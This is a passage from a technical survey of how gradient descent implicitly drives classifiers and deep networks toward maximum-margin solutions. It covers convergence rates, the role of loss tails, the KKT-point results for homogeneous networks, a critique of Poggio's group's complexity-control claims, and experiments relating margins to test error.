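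The error in direction comes from the remainder r(t), which is bounded for almost all datasets. Because ‖w‖ grows like ln t, the distance between w/‖w‖ and the maximum-margin direction is then of order 1/ln t. For the exceptional datasets it is of order (ln ln t)/ln t. The gap between the normalised margin and γ shrinks like 1/ln t for all datasets. Soudry and colleagues constructed an example showing that these rates cannot be improved in general, except perhaps for the ln ln t factor.

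At a rate of 1/ln t, halving the distance requires squaring the time, as the table shows between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000. The loss shrinks by a factor of a thousand over the same period. Practical training stops long before this limit, although Bao proves that training can roughly align with the best direction much earlier than the asymptotic rate suggests.

The distance also depends on the number of training examples, n. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) proved in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* that, with a constant step size and the exponential loss, the distance is of order (ln n)/(ln t), and that this is tight in both n and t. The two-point example shows how the ln n factor can arise. If the dataset contains N copies of (3, 1) instead of one, the second weight levels off at ln(1 + 3.5N)/7. For 100 copies this is 0.84, about four times the value for a single copy.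 The angle after a long time is larger by the same factor, although the limiting direction is still (1, 0).

The convergence is slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so a fixed step size produces ever smaller movements. Dividing each gradient by the current loss removes this effect. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that with such steps the margin gap under the exponential loss falls at a rate of (ln t)/√t. Ji and Telgarsky improved this to 1/t by keeping the step size constant after the division. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky, 2021) reached (ln t)/t² by adding a form of momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next. A linear classifier can therefore reach nearly the maximum margin in reasonable time, but plain gradient descent is too slow to be a good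 method for this.

### The same limit from a vanishing penalty

Statisticians already knew of a similar result for explicit penalties. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, considered the weights that exactly minimise the training loss plus a penalty on their size, and asked what happens as the penalty shrinks to zero. With a penalty on the squared length, this amounts to weight decay that becomes ever weaker. On separable data, the direction of the solution converges to the maximum-margin direction if the loss ℓ decreases quickly enough that, for every ε between 0 and 1,

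ℓ((1 − ε)m) / ℓ(m) → ∞ as m → ∞.

For the exponential loss, the ratio is e^(εm), which grows without limit as m increases. For the loss 1/m, the ratio is 1/(1 − ε) at every margin, so the condition fails.

The proof compares two directions whose smallest margins are a and b, with a larger than b. When both vectors have length s, the first has a total loss of at most nℓ(sa), because all n examples have margins of at least sa. The second has a total loss of at least ℓ(sb), from its worst example alone. Under the condition, ℓ(sb)/ℓ(sa) exceeds n once s is large enough, so the direction with the larger margin has the lower loss. The solution grows without bound as the penalty vanishes, so its direction approaches the one with the largest margin.

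Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) drew the parallel with boosting in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*. In boosting, the relevant size is the sum of the absolute voting weights, and relaxing a limit on that sum leads to the largest margin relative to the sum.

Neither result covers gradient descent without a penalty. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) connects them to that case. For any convex loss that keeps decreasing towards zero, it compares gradient descent with the lowest-loss weights of length at most B as B grows. On separable data, if either converges to a direction, the other converges to the same direction.

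One half of the proof uses a property of gradient descent on convex functions. If the step size is small enough, no step moves the weights further from a vector with lower loss. One such vector is the one with the lowest loss among those of length B. While the weights are shorter than B, their loss is higher than this vector's, so they cannot move away from it. They therefore cannot keep heading in a different direction, because that would eventually take them further from it.

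Ji and colleagues also extended the result to data that are only partly separable. The weights converge to finite values in the directions spanned by the inseparable examples and go to infinity in the remaining directions. Gradient descent again follows the best weights of limited length.

The loss must keep decreasing as the margin m grows for this result to hold. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is the usual loss for support vector machines, and it leads to the maximum margin when combined with a vanishing penalty. But it reaches zero at a margin of 1, and Nacson and colleagues point out that without a penalty, gradient descent therefore typically stops at finite weights that depend on where it started. The square loss also has a minimum at finite weights, and on the two points above it gives a different direction from the maximum-margin one.

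### Why the tail has to be exponential, or close to it

A loss can keep decreasing for ever without leading to the maximum margin. The outcome depends on how the examples' relative pulls on the weights change as the weights grow. Under the exponential loss, doubling all the margins squares the ratio between any two pulls, so the closest examples come to dominate. Under the loss 1/m, where m is an example's margin, the pull is 1/m², so doubling all the margins makes every pull four times weaker and leaves the ratios unchanged. Examples far from the boundary therefore keep their relative influence however long training lasts.

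The effect is easy to calculate for the two points (1, 0) and (3, 1), using a loss that behaves like 1/m at large margins. In the limit, the weights must point in the same direction as their own total pull. If they point along (1, r), the margins are in the ratio 1 to 3 + r, so the total pull is proportional to

(1, 0) + (3, 1)/(3 + r)².

This is parallel to (1, r) when r is about 0.080. The weights therefore stay permanently tilted by 0.080 radians, and the normalised margin ends at 0.997 instead of 1. With 100 copies of (3, 1), the tilt grows to 0.31 radians and the margin falls to 0.952. Under the exponential loss, as calculated above, the extra copies delay convergence but do not change the limit.

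The margin falls only slightly short of the maximum here, but the gap can be large. Ji and colleagues proved that for a loss with the tail m^(−b), there are datasets of n examples whose maximum margin stays constant as n grows, while gradient descent ends at a margin of order n^(−1/(b+1)). For b = 1, making such a dataset 100 times larger makes the final margin about ten times smaller. They also constructed a decreasing convex loss that alternates endlessly between the shapes e^(−m) and 1/m, so that the direction of the weights oscillates without converging.

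Nacson and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that gradient descent reaches the maximum margin whenever the slope of the loss shrinks faster than every power m^(−M), even if the tail is not exactly exponential. This boundary is sharp: *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models* (2019) notes that the loss 1/m, or e^(−ln m), may fail to give the maximum margin, while e^(−(ln m)^(1+ε)) gives it for any positive ε.

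Among the tails that lead to the maximum margin, the exponential tail gives the fastest convergence for a fixed step size. Nacson and colleagues proved this for a broad family of losses, assuming that the weights and gradients converge in direction. With heavier tails, the margin gap shrinks no faster than 1/ln t. With lighter tails, it can shrink more slowly. If the slope falls like e^(−m²), for example, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√(ln t). Part of the reason is that a margin of about √(ln t) is then enough to reduce the slope to 1/t, so the weights grow more slowly and take longer to outgrow the remainder. Nacson and colleagues suggested that the exponential tail's faster convergence might help explain why practitioners prefer losses with such tails, but they had no intuitive explanation for why it is optimal. Ji and colleagues wrote that the poorer margins from polynomial tails do not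 fully explain why people avoid those losses.

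## The extension to deep networks and the claim of hidden complexity control

A deep network's margins are not linear in its weights, so the theorem for linear classifiers does not carry over directly. Lyu and Li proved a weaker version in 2019. Once a homogeneous network classifies all its training data correctly, gradient flow never decreases a smoothed version of its normalised margin, and the direction of the weights approaches KKT points of the margin problem. Around the same time, Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT derived equations for the size and direction of each layer's weights. They concluded that gradient descent controls the complexity of deep networks without any explicit penalty, a conclusion that the theorems partly support and partly contradict.

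### The smoothed margin

Let θ be the vector of all the weights, L the order of homogeneity, and m₁ to mₙ the margins of the training examples. The total exponential loss is J = e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−mₙ). Lyu and Li's smoothed margin is

G = ln(1/J) / ‖θ‖^L.

The loss J lies between e^(−q) and n·e^(−q), where q is the smallest margin and n is the number of examples. So ln(1/J) lies between q − ln n and q. Dividing ln(1/J) and q by ‖θ‖^L gives the smoothed margin and the normalised margin respectively, so the smoothed margin never exceeds the normalised margin, and the gap between them vanishes as the weights grow. For 50,000 examples ln n is 10.8, so the two can differ a lot until q is well above 10.8.

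The smoothing is necessary because the normalised margin itself can fall. Take a linear classifier, for which L = 1, with one training example at (1, 0) and a hundred copies of (0, 1), all labelled +1. If the weights are (10, 10.1), the single example has the smallest margin, but the hundred copies together contribute a gradient about 90 times as large. Gradient flow therefore mainly increases the second weight, so the norm of the weights initially grows proportionally faster than the smallest margin, and the normalised margin falls.

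| Time | Weights | Normalised margin | Smoothed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 10.1) | 0.704 | 0.386 |
| 22,000 | (10.7, 14.6) | 0.590 | 0.530 |
| 2.2 million | (14.6, 19.2) | 0.605 | 0.577 |
| 22 billion | (23.8, 28.4) | 0.642 | 0.624 |

The normalised margin starts close to its maximum of 0.707, drops, and recovers very slowly. The smoothed margin rises throughout.

### Why it cannot fall

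Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, give a short proof. Taking logarithms,

ln G = ln ln(1/J) − L ln ‖θ‖,

so G cannot fall if the first term always grows at least as fast as the second. Let ∇J be the gradient of the loss. Under gradient flow J falls at the rate ‖∇J‖², so the first term grows at the rate ‖∇J‖² / (J ln(1/J)). The weights move at speed ‖∇J‖, and their length cannot grow faster than that, so the second term grows at a rate of at most L‖∇J‖/‖θ‖. It is therefore enough to show that

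‖θ‖ ‖∇J‖ ≥ L J ln(1/J).

This is where homogeneity comes in. Multiplying the weights by c multiplies every margin by c^L. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity, θ·∇mᵢ = L mᵢ. The direction of descent is −∇J = Σ e^(−mᵢ)∇mᵢ, so

θ·(−∇J) = L Σ e^(−mᵢ) mᵢ ≥ L J × (smallest margin) ≥ L J ln(1/J).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖θ‖‖∇J‖ ≥ θ·(−∇J), which completes the proof.

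The argument needs J to be below 1 at some time, which guarantees that every example is classified correctly and makes ln(1/J) positive. It does not depend on the network's depth, width or initialisation, and it does not describe training before the data are separated.

Equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz step requires the weights to move straight outwards, without turning. So whenever the direction changes, G strictly increases.

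Lyu and Li also proved that the loss falls to zero like 1/(t (ln t)^(2−2/L)) and that the norm of the weights, ‖θ‖, grows to infinity like (ln t)^(1/L). This growth is very slow for a deep network. Suppose a network has five layers with a single weight each, all equal, and one training example with input 1 and label +1. After a million units of time, the product of the five weights is about 20, but each weight is only about 1.8.

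The results also hold for the logistic loss and cross-entropy, with suitably adjusted definitions. Another variant divides ln(1/J) by the product norm ρ instead of ‖θ‖^L, and Lyu and Li showed that this version does not fall either. For gradient descent with finite steps, their proof requires the network to be smooth in its weights, which excludes ReLU networks. In *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) filled much of this gap by analysing ReLU-type networks without biases, trained with constant steps on random batches of examples. They showed that if the network keeps classifying the data correctly with a positive normalised margin late in training, the direction of its weights approaches the set of critical points of the normalised margin.

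### Where the direction ends up

G never falls, but it could still level off at a low value, so the next step is to describe the limit. Lyu and Li split the velocity of the weights into a part that changes their norm and a part that changes their direction. For each unit increase in ln ‖θ‖, ln G rises by at least L times the square of the rate at which the direction turns. G is bounded above, because no direction has an infinite normalised margin, while ln ‖θ‖ grows without bound. There must therefore be arbitrarily late times when the direction hardly turns.

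At such a moment the weights are nearly parallel to the total pull, Σ e^(−mᵢ)∇mᵢ, and the exponential factors concentrate that pull on the examples with the smallest margins. Rescale the weights so that the smallest margin is 1. In the limit they satisfy the KKT conditions for the margin problem, which is to find the shortest θ that gives every example a margin of at least 1. These are the conditions given earlier for a linear classifier, with the gradient ∇mᵢ in place of zᵢ, so θ is a sum of the gradients of the examples with the smallest margin, with coefficients that are zero or positive. (Where a ReLU has a kink and no single gradient exists, the theory allows any weighted average of the gradients nearby.)

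In a deep network, the gradients of the output change with the weights, so satisfying the KKT conditions no longer guarantees the maximum margin. Lyu and Li showed that the limiting weights are still the maximum-margin solution of a linear problem whose inputs are the network's gradients, fixed at their values at the limit. Different weights would give different gradients and possibly a larger margin. Lyu and Li considered convergence to KKT points "perhaps the best we can hope for" without further assumptions, because gradient descent uses only the local slope of the loss.

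They also left open whether the direction of the weights converges. Their theorem covers every direction the weights keep returning to, and there could be many. They constructed a smooth homogeneous function, based on a surface shaped like a Mexican hat, on which gradient flow circles forever without converging in direction.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction of the weights, θ/‖θ‖, converges for practical homogeneous networks because the path it traces has finite length. They assumed that the network's output is definable, a technical condition that excludes functions with endless oscillations. Networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers satisfy this condition, but the Mexican-hat function does not. The normalised margin of every training example also converges, so the classifier approaches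 a fixed limit even though its weights keep growing. For networks with sufficiently smooth gradients, they also proved that the direction of descent converges to the direction of the weights.

### KKT points that are not maxima

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, asked whether the limiting KKT point actually maximises the margin. They found that it need not be even a local maximum, in a network small enough to check by hand. It has two hidden ReLU neurons,

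f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x),

and two training examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose that at the start w₁ has a positive inner product with both inputs, w₂ has a negative one with both, and v₁ is positive. The second neuron then outputs zero on both examples. Its gradient is zero, so its weights never change. The first neuron grows without limit, and the second becomes negligible by comparison.

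Rescaling the limit so that both margins are 1 gives w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2 and a second neuron with zero weights, so the squared length of the weights is 8. Using one neuron for each example gives the same margins with a squared length of 3.88. The order of this network is 2, so gradient flow ends with a normalised margin of 1/8, or 0.125, although 0.258 is possible.

A small change improves on the limit. Suppose the first neuron is tilted slightly, so that v₁w₁ changes from (0, 4) to (0.01, 3.96). The first example keeps its margin of 1, and the second example's margin drops to 0.98. A very small second neuron, active only on the second example, can restore the missing 0.02. The squared length then falls to 7.96, and smaller tilts also reduce it. The margin divided by the product norm improves too, because the margin is still 1 and the product norm falls from 4 to 3.98.

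If the weights in this example start in random directions, as they do under ordinary random initialisation, the conditions for this failure hold about 0.6% of the time, counting both ways of assigning the two roles. In a wide network, some neuron would almost certainly start out active on just one of the inputs, and the argument would no longer apply. When the failure occurs, the loss of margin can be arbitrarily large. With inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), gradient flow ends with a normalised margin about 50 times smaller than the best possible.

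Other counterexamples in the paper start from special weights. One is a three-layer network with f(x) = a₁a₂a₃x₁ + b₁b₂b₃x₂, a single training example (1, 1) labelled +1, and all six weights starting at 1. The a's and b's stay equal by symmetry, which gives a normalised margin of 0.136, compared with 0.192 if the network used only the a's. This result depends on the weights starting exactly equal. If the three a's start equal to each other and slightly above the b's, the difference 1/b − 1/a stays constant, so the b's stay bounded while the a's grow without bound. The limit is then the maximum-margin direction, but because the weights grow like (ln t)^(1/3), a tiny initial difference would take an extremely long time to matter.

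Vardi and colleagues also found conditions that do guarantee a maximum. The second column of the table gives conditions on the limiting weights.

| Network | Condition | What gradient flow reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected linear network, any depth | None | Global maximum |
| Two-layer linear, no shared weights | Every hidden neuron has non-zero incoming weights | Global maximum |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | Every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example | Local maximum, not always global |
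| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | Same as above | Not always a local maximum |
| Three or more layers, each neuron connected to only one in the next | Same as above | Not always a local maximum |

The fourth row matters for image classifiers because they are usually convolutional, and so use the same weights at many positions in the image. Its counterexample also starts from special weights, and these results don't show how often real training ends at a poor KKT point.

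Some recent work identifies the limit exactly in very small cases. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) gives conditions on the initial weights and step size under which gradient descent converges to a particular KKT direction. For other training methods, Tsilivis and colleagues extended the theorem to a family that measures the size of a step differently from gradient descent, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two popular optimisers.

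### Networks that are not homogeneous

The theorems above do not cover networks with skip connections or with biases in later layers. Ji and Telgarsky nevertheless saw the margins converge in a DenseNet, an image classifier with both, and posed the extension to such networks as an open problem. Cai, Zhou and colleagues solved it for a broad class of networks in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025).

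They allow an error in Euler's identity. A network is nearly homogeneous of order M if θ·∇f − Mf grows more slowly than ‖θ‖^M and if f and its gradient satisfy some limits on their size. An example is a single neuron with a skip connection, f = wx + aσ(wx), where w, a and x are numbers. When wx is positive, θ·∇f is wx + 2awx, so θ·∇f − 2f is −wx. This grows like the first power of the weights, while the main term of f, awx, grows like the second, so the network is nearly homogeneous of order 2.

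The definition covers biases, residual connections and several smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as GELU. A ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, is nearly homogeneous of order 50 if it has no batch normalisation.

Cai and colleagues subtract a correction from ln(1/J) to allow for the error. They prove that, under gradient flow, the resulting modified margin increases and the direction of the weights converges. Training must first reach J < e^(−p(‖θ‖)), where p is a polynomial that bounds the lower-order terms. The homogeneous case requires only J < 1. Some weights satisfy the stricter condition whenever the main part of the network can separate the data. They prove that training reaches such weights in one two-layer residual network, starting from zero, on symmetric and linearly separable data.

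The limiting direction is again a KKT point, but this part of the theorem requires continuous gradients, which ReLU networks don't have. The margin problem also involves only the part of the network that dominates when the weights are very large. In the single-neuron example, that part is aσ(wx), without the skip connection. Since ‖θ‖ grows like (ln t)^(1/M), a residual network with 50 layers would stay far from this limit in any realistic training run. The theorem shows that margin growth does not depend on exact homogeneity, but its description of the limiting direction is less informative about practical residual networks.

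The theory still leaves out normalisation layers and softmax attention, which is standard in language models. Their outputs stay bounded however large their weights become, which the definition does not allow.

### Size and direction, layer by layer

Poggio's group approached the same question through the weights of each layer. In their first version of the argument, *Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018), they approximated the training dynamics near a minimum of the loss by a linear system, then applied the known results for linear classifiers. They justified the approximation with the Hartman–Grobman theorem, by which a nonlinear system behaves like its linear approximation near certain equilibria. An exponential-type loss has its minimum only at infinity, so they added a small weight decay and let it shrink to zero. This argument is weak because the linear approximation preserves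 the general pattern of the trajectories but not lengths, so the theorem cannot by itself identify the smallest-norm solution.

The later papers use a more direct derivation. Poggio and colleagues gave a short account of it in their 2020 paper, and Banburski, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Theory III*, gave a longer one. As before, write the weights of layer k as W_k = ρ_k V_k, where ρ_k is their size and V_k has length 1, and treat each matrix as a long vector. Differentiating with respect to time gives

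dW_k/dt = (dρ_k/dt) V_k + ρ_k (dV_k/dt).

Because V_k always has length 1, it can only turn, so dV_k/dt is perpendicular to V_k. Taking the inner product with V_k therefore isolates the change in size, and the rest is the change in direction:

dρ_k/dt = V_k·(dW_k/dt),

dV_k/dt = (1/ρ_k) [dW_k/dt − V_k (V_k·dW_k/dt)].

The expression in square brackets is the part of the layer's movement that is perpendicular to V_k.

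Now let gᵢ be the margin of example i under the normalised network, so that its actual margin is ρgᵢ, where ρ is the product norm. Gradient flow on the exponential loss moves W_k at the rate (ρ/ρ_k) Σ e^(−ρgᵢ) ∂gᵢ/∂V_k. The network is homogeneous of order 1 in each layer separately, so Euler's identity gives V_k·∂gᵢ/∂V_k = gᵢ. Substituting both,

dρ_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k) Σ e^(−ρgᵢ) gᵢ,

dV_k/dt = (ρ/ρ_k²) Σ e^(−ρgᵢ) (∂gᵢ/∂V_k − gᵢV_k).

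Once the data are separated, every gᵢ is positive, so every layer grows. Multiplying the first equation by ρ_k gives a growth rate for ρ_k² that does not depend on k. The differences between the layers' squared sizes therefore stay constant while the sizes go to infinity, so the ratios between the sizes tend to 1.

In the second equation, the term −gᵢV_k keeps V_k at length 1. Poggio and colleagues compared this with explicitly constrained minimisation of the loss over V_k, with its length held at 1, which gives the same equation with ρ in place of ρ/ρ_k². For given sizes, the two procedures move V_k at different speeds but stop at the same points. The explicitly constrained procedure also coincides with weight normalisation. Poggio and colleagues concluded that ordinary gradient descent contains a hidden unit-norm constraint, and that this constraint is the source of complexity control.

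The derivation is correct, but the constraint does less than this conclusion suggests. V_k has length 1 by definition, whatever the loss. The constraint also doesn't exclude any classifier, since every homogeneous network, including one that has memorised random labels, makes the same predictions as its normalised version. The class of normalised networks has a fixed Rademacher complexity, but the margin bound divides that complexity by the normalised margin. Useful complexity control therefore depends on the direction that training selects.

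### The limit of large weights

To find that direction, Poggio and colleagues first held ρ fixed and minimised Σ e^(−ρgᵢ) over the V_k. A minimum exists because vectors of length 1 form a closed and bounded set. As ρ grows, the example with the smallest gᵢ dominates the sum, so the minimising direction approaches the one with the largest normalised margin. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (Poggio, Banburski and Liao, 2019) states this as a theorem, adapted from Rosset, Zhu and Hastie's result on vanishing penalties. The theorem holds for deep networks as long as the minimum at each ρ is global.

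By the rescaling argument given earlier, the maximum-margin solution is also the minimum-norm solution. For deep networks, the norm can be either the product norm ρ or the length of θ, because minimising one also minimises the other. For a given ρ, the sum of the squared layer norms is smallest when all L layers have equal norm, and it then equals Lρ^(2/L), which increases with ρ.

The last step, from these minimisers to gradient descent, is heuristic. Gradient descent changes size and direction together, rather than holding ρ fixed until the direction has settled. Banburski and colleagues argued that both procedures have the same stationary points at any given ρ, but that does not show that training is at such a point when it reaches that ρ. A stationary point may also not be a minimum of the loss. The 2020 paper describes these points in one place as satisfying necessary and sufficient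 conditions for a minimum, and in another only as likely to be local minima.

Part of the argument in *Theory III* also assumes that a single training example eventually dominates the loss, in which case the smallest margin does increase. But Banburski and colleagues acknowledged that this dominance may never occur in a finite training run, and it never occurs in the two-neuron case above, because the two training examples have equal margins in the limit.

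The theorems of the previous subsections settle most of these points.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Equations for size and direction | Exact for gradient flow wherever the network is differentiable |
| Unit length of V_k | True by definition, for any loss |
| Growth of ρ to infinity after separation | Proved |
| Best direction at fixed ρ tends to the maximum margin as ρ grows | Proved for global minimisers |
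| Direction converges during training | Assumed by Poggio's group; proved by Ji and Telgarsky |
| Limiting direction is a KKT point | Proved by Lyu and Li |
| Limiting direction maximises the margin | Heuristic, and false in general, as Vardi and colleagues showed |
| The selected solution predicts well on new data | Argued by analogy with simpler models |

### The claim to have solved the puzzle

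The abstract of the 2020 paper says that networks with more weights than data predict well, and that for exponential-type losses "we solve this puzzle". The main text is more careful, calling the mechanism the likely starting point for explaining prediction performance and a prerequisite for a full explanation.

The link to test error rests mainly on stability, meaning that a learning method's output changes little when one training example is replaced. Poggio and colleagues argued that weights of minimum norm make the solution as stable as possible, which suggests a low expected error. They supported this by analogy with kernel methods, which are linear in their weights and can predict well while fitting the training data exactly. They also showed that once the weights of a five-layer convolutional network outnumbered the training examples, adding neurons did not raise its test error on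 CIFAR-10. This result is consistent with their account but doesn't distinguish that account from other accounts of implicit bias.

The paper acknowledges that a deep network has many margin maximisers, and that the one gradient descent reaches depends on the path it takes. These solutions generally differ in test performance, and the paper leaves open which conditions lead to the best one. This is a large gap, because maximising the margin does not determine how well a network predicts. The problem doesn't arise for linear classifiers, because their maximum-margin direction is unique.

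More damagingly, Banburski and colleagues admit in *Theory III* that the mechanism accounts for what happens when the number of training examples grows and the network stays fixed, but "does not explain the more common regime" in which the weights far outnumber the examples. That regime is the one that made deep networks puzzling in the first place. They expected networks in it to behave like linear models that fit the data exactly, where test error can be low even when it is far from training error.

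The theorems require only that the network separates its training data, so they apply equally when the labels are random. The smoothed margin still grows and the direction still converges to a KKT point, but test accuracy stays at chance. The size of the normalised margin that training reaches could distinguish random labels from real ones, and Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had found smaller normalised margins with random labels. However, none of the theorems in this section predicts that size from the data. Whether margins explain test error must therefore be tested empirically, and Lyu and Li began this work by tracking margins during training.

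### The conjecture about the square loss

The account of Poggio's group also applied only to exponential-type losses. The 2018 memo explains why they expected the square loss to behave differently. For a linear model, the starting point stops mattering under an exponential-type loss, but gradient descent on the square loss reaches the minimum-norm solution only from zero or very small weights. The group's linear approximation of a deep network near a minimum did not start from zero, so their argument gave no minimum-norm solution for the square loss.

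The memo illustrates this with the shape of the loss near its minimum. When a network has many more weights than training examples, the square loss typically has a flat valley, and gradient descent stops where it reaches the floor. Under cross-entropy, the floor keeps sloping slightly downwards towards larger weights, so training continues along it.

In the 2020 paper, Poggio and colleagues reported finding no mechanism for the square loss that regularises as robustly. They conjectured that networks with more than two layers trained with the square loss do not converge to minimum-norm solutions, excluding networks that reduce to kernel methods. But a version of *Theory III* from the same year suggests that the weights of each layer do converge to local minimum-norm solutions under the square loss. Poggio's group later reversed the conjecture.

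## Whether measured margins track test error

The margin account predicts that further training should keep raising a network's normalised margin after the network has fitted its training data, and that networks with larger normalised margins should have lower test error. Experiments have confirmed that the margin keeps growing in networks close to those the theorems cover. The link to test error is much weaker and depends on how researchers measure the margin, which networks they compare and which training settings they vary.

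### Training far past zero error

Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. They removed the biases from all but the first layer to make the network homogeneous, and also trained a copy with all its biases. With a fixed step size, both fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin (here the margin divided by the product norm ρ) kept rising after that, but only to about 0.00018 by the end.

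To take training further, the researchers made the step size inversely proportional to the current loss, much like the faster methods for linear classifiers described earlier. The loss soon fell below the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent, so they had to rescale it during the calculation. The table gives results for the copy of the network without bias terms in its later layers.

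| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The normalised margin grew about 21-fold, as the theory predicts. A loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² corresponds to a smallest unnormalised margin of about 2,000, up from at most a few dozen after 38 epochs. The product norm therefore grew by a factor of between about 3 and 8, and the rest of the growth in the unnormalised margin, a factor of 21, came from changes in the direction of the weights.

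Test error on MNIST rose slightly, from 0.7% to 0.9%. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, but Lyu and Li saw a similar result on CIFAR-10 with a version of VGG-16, a deeper image classifier. The normalised margin increased, while test accuracy changed only slightly.

This doesn't contradict the margin bounds, because they were vacuous throughout training. For 60,000 training images and inputs of length 1, the complexity term of the product-norm bound given earlier is about 140 after 38 epochs and about 7 after 10,000. Both numbers are larger for actual MNIST images, which are longer than 1. The result does count against the stronger claim that networks predict well because their margins keep growing, since this network predicted at least as well before most of the growth. Lyu and Li left the discrepancy for future work. They pointed to Wei and Ma, who proved a bound using a different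 quantity, the all-layer margin, and improved generalisation in experiments by enlarging that margin.

Longer training made the network more robust. Lyu and Li measured how far an image must move, in Euclidean distance, before the network misclassifies it. If the normalised output changes by at most β per unit of movement, this distance is at least the normalised margin divided by β. On the training images, the final network was clearly more robust than the one after 38 epochs. On test images, the networks were almost equally robust to movements below about 0.2, but the longer-trained ones were more robust to larger movements. Robustness grew more slowly than the margin, perhaps because β also changed during training.

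These runs are still a standard reference. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), an essay on how machine learning researchers should test ideas, cites them as a model case of using a modest experiment to check for a visible pattern that a theory predicts.

The margin grows less reliably outside the conditions of the theorems. In *Position*, a paper on the fragility of measures computed from trained networks, Zhang and Louis (2025) tracked the path norm divided by the margin for a 50-layer residual network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. To compute the path norm, one squares every weight, feeds the resulting network an input of all ones, adds up the outputs and takes the square root. Zhang and Louis also divide by the number of training examples before taking the root. When the ratio falls, the margin is growing relative to the weights.

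With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the network fitted its training set after about 27 epochs, and the ratio then gradually fell. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, fitting took about 114 epochs, and the ratio then rose. Test error was similar with both. These results don't contradict the theorems, because the path norm differs from the norms in the theorems and a standard residual network is not homogeneous. But a practitioner can't assume that every normalised margin grows in every network trained on cross-entropy.

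### Predicting test performance from many margins

Other researchers have compared many networks instead of following one, usually to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. The most impressive correlations come from *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018), which measured margins inside the network as well as at its output.

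For a given layer, they estimated how far an example's representation (the list of numbers the layer produces) would have to move before the predicted class changed. They took the output for the correct class, subtracted the output for its closest rival, and divided by the length of the gradient of this difference with respect to the representation. They then divided by the overall spread of the representations at that layer, so that multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant doesn't change the result.

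They did this at the input and three hidden layers, and summarised each layer's margins by the median, the two quartiles and two limits that mark the range without outliers. They then used a linear regression on the logarithms of these 20 numbers to predict the gap. The table shows the share of variation in the gap that each regression explained, adjusted for the number of predictors.

| Predictors | 216 convolutional networks, CIFAR-10 | 216 residual networks, CIFAR-10 | 324 residual networks, CIFAR-100 |
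|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 numbers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| All 20, without dividing by the spread | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Five numbers from the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Output margins divided by the 2017 spectral complexity | 0.73 | – | – |

The regression also predicted well on networks that were not used to fit it, explaining 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96 of the variation. Margins therefore carry a great deal of information about test performance, but the results give the margin theory more limited support. The regression coefficients were fitted separately for each collection, using networks whose gaps were already known, and the theory does not predict those coefficients. The margins are also distances in representation space, and no theorem shows that gradient descent enlarges them.

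The collections also made the task easier. Some of the convolutional networks were trained on data with 20% wrong labels. Others had weight penalties so strong that their training accuracy dropped, which shrinks the gap between training and test accuracy without improving predictions. A measure can therefore score well by detecting poor fitting or bad labels, even if it would not help choose between two ordinary networks.

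Banburski and colleagues examined the whole distribution of output margins in *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021). They trained 100 convolutional networks on 10,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, varying only the spread of the random starting weights, from 0.01 to 0.05. Networks that started with smaller weights had lower test error, and their normalised margins, sorted from smallest to largest, were higher and rose more steeply at the start. The area under the curve of sorted margins predicted how the networks ranked on test performance.

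This fits the lesson from boosting that the smallest margin alone is not enough to predict test error. It also shows how far practical training is from the limit that the theorems describe. For linear classifiers the starting weights have no effect on the limiting direction, but here they clearly affected both the margins and the test error. The experiment varied only one setting, so it cannot show whether smaller starting weights lower test error by raising the margins or do both independently.

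### Correlations across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tried to deal with such confounding by varying seven settings at once: depth, width, batch size, step size, weight decay, optimiser and the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Three values of each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset of photographed house numbers, SVHN, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network once its cross-entropy reached about 0.01, so that all the networks fitted the training data about equally closely.

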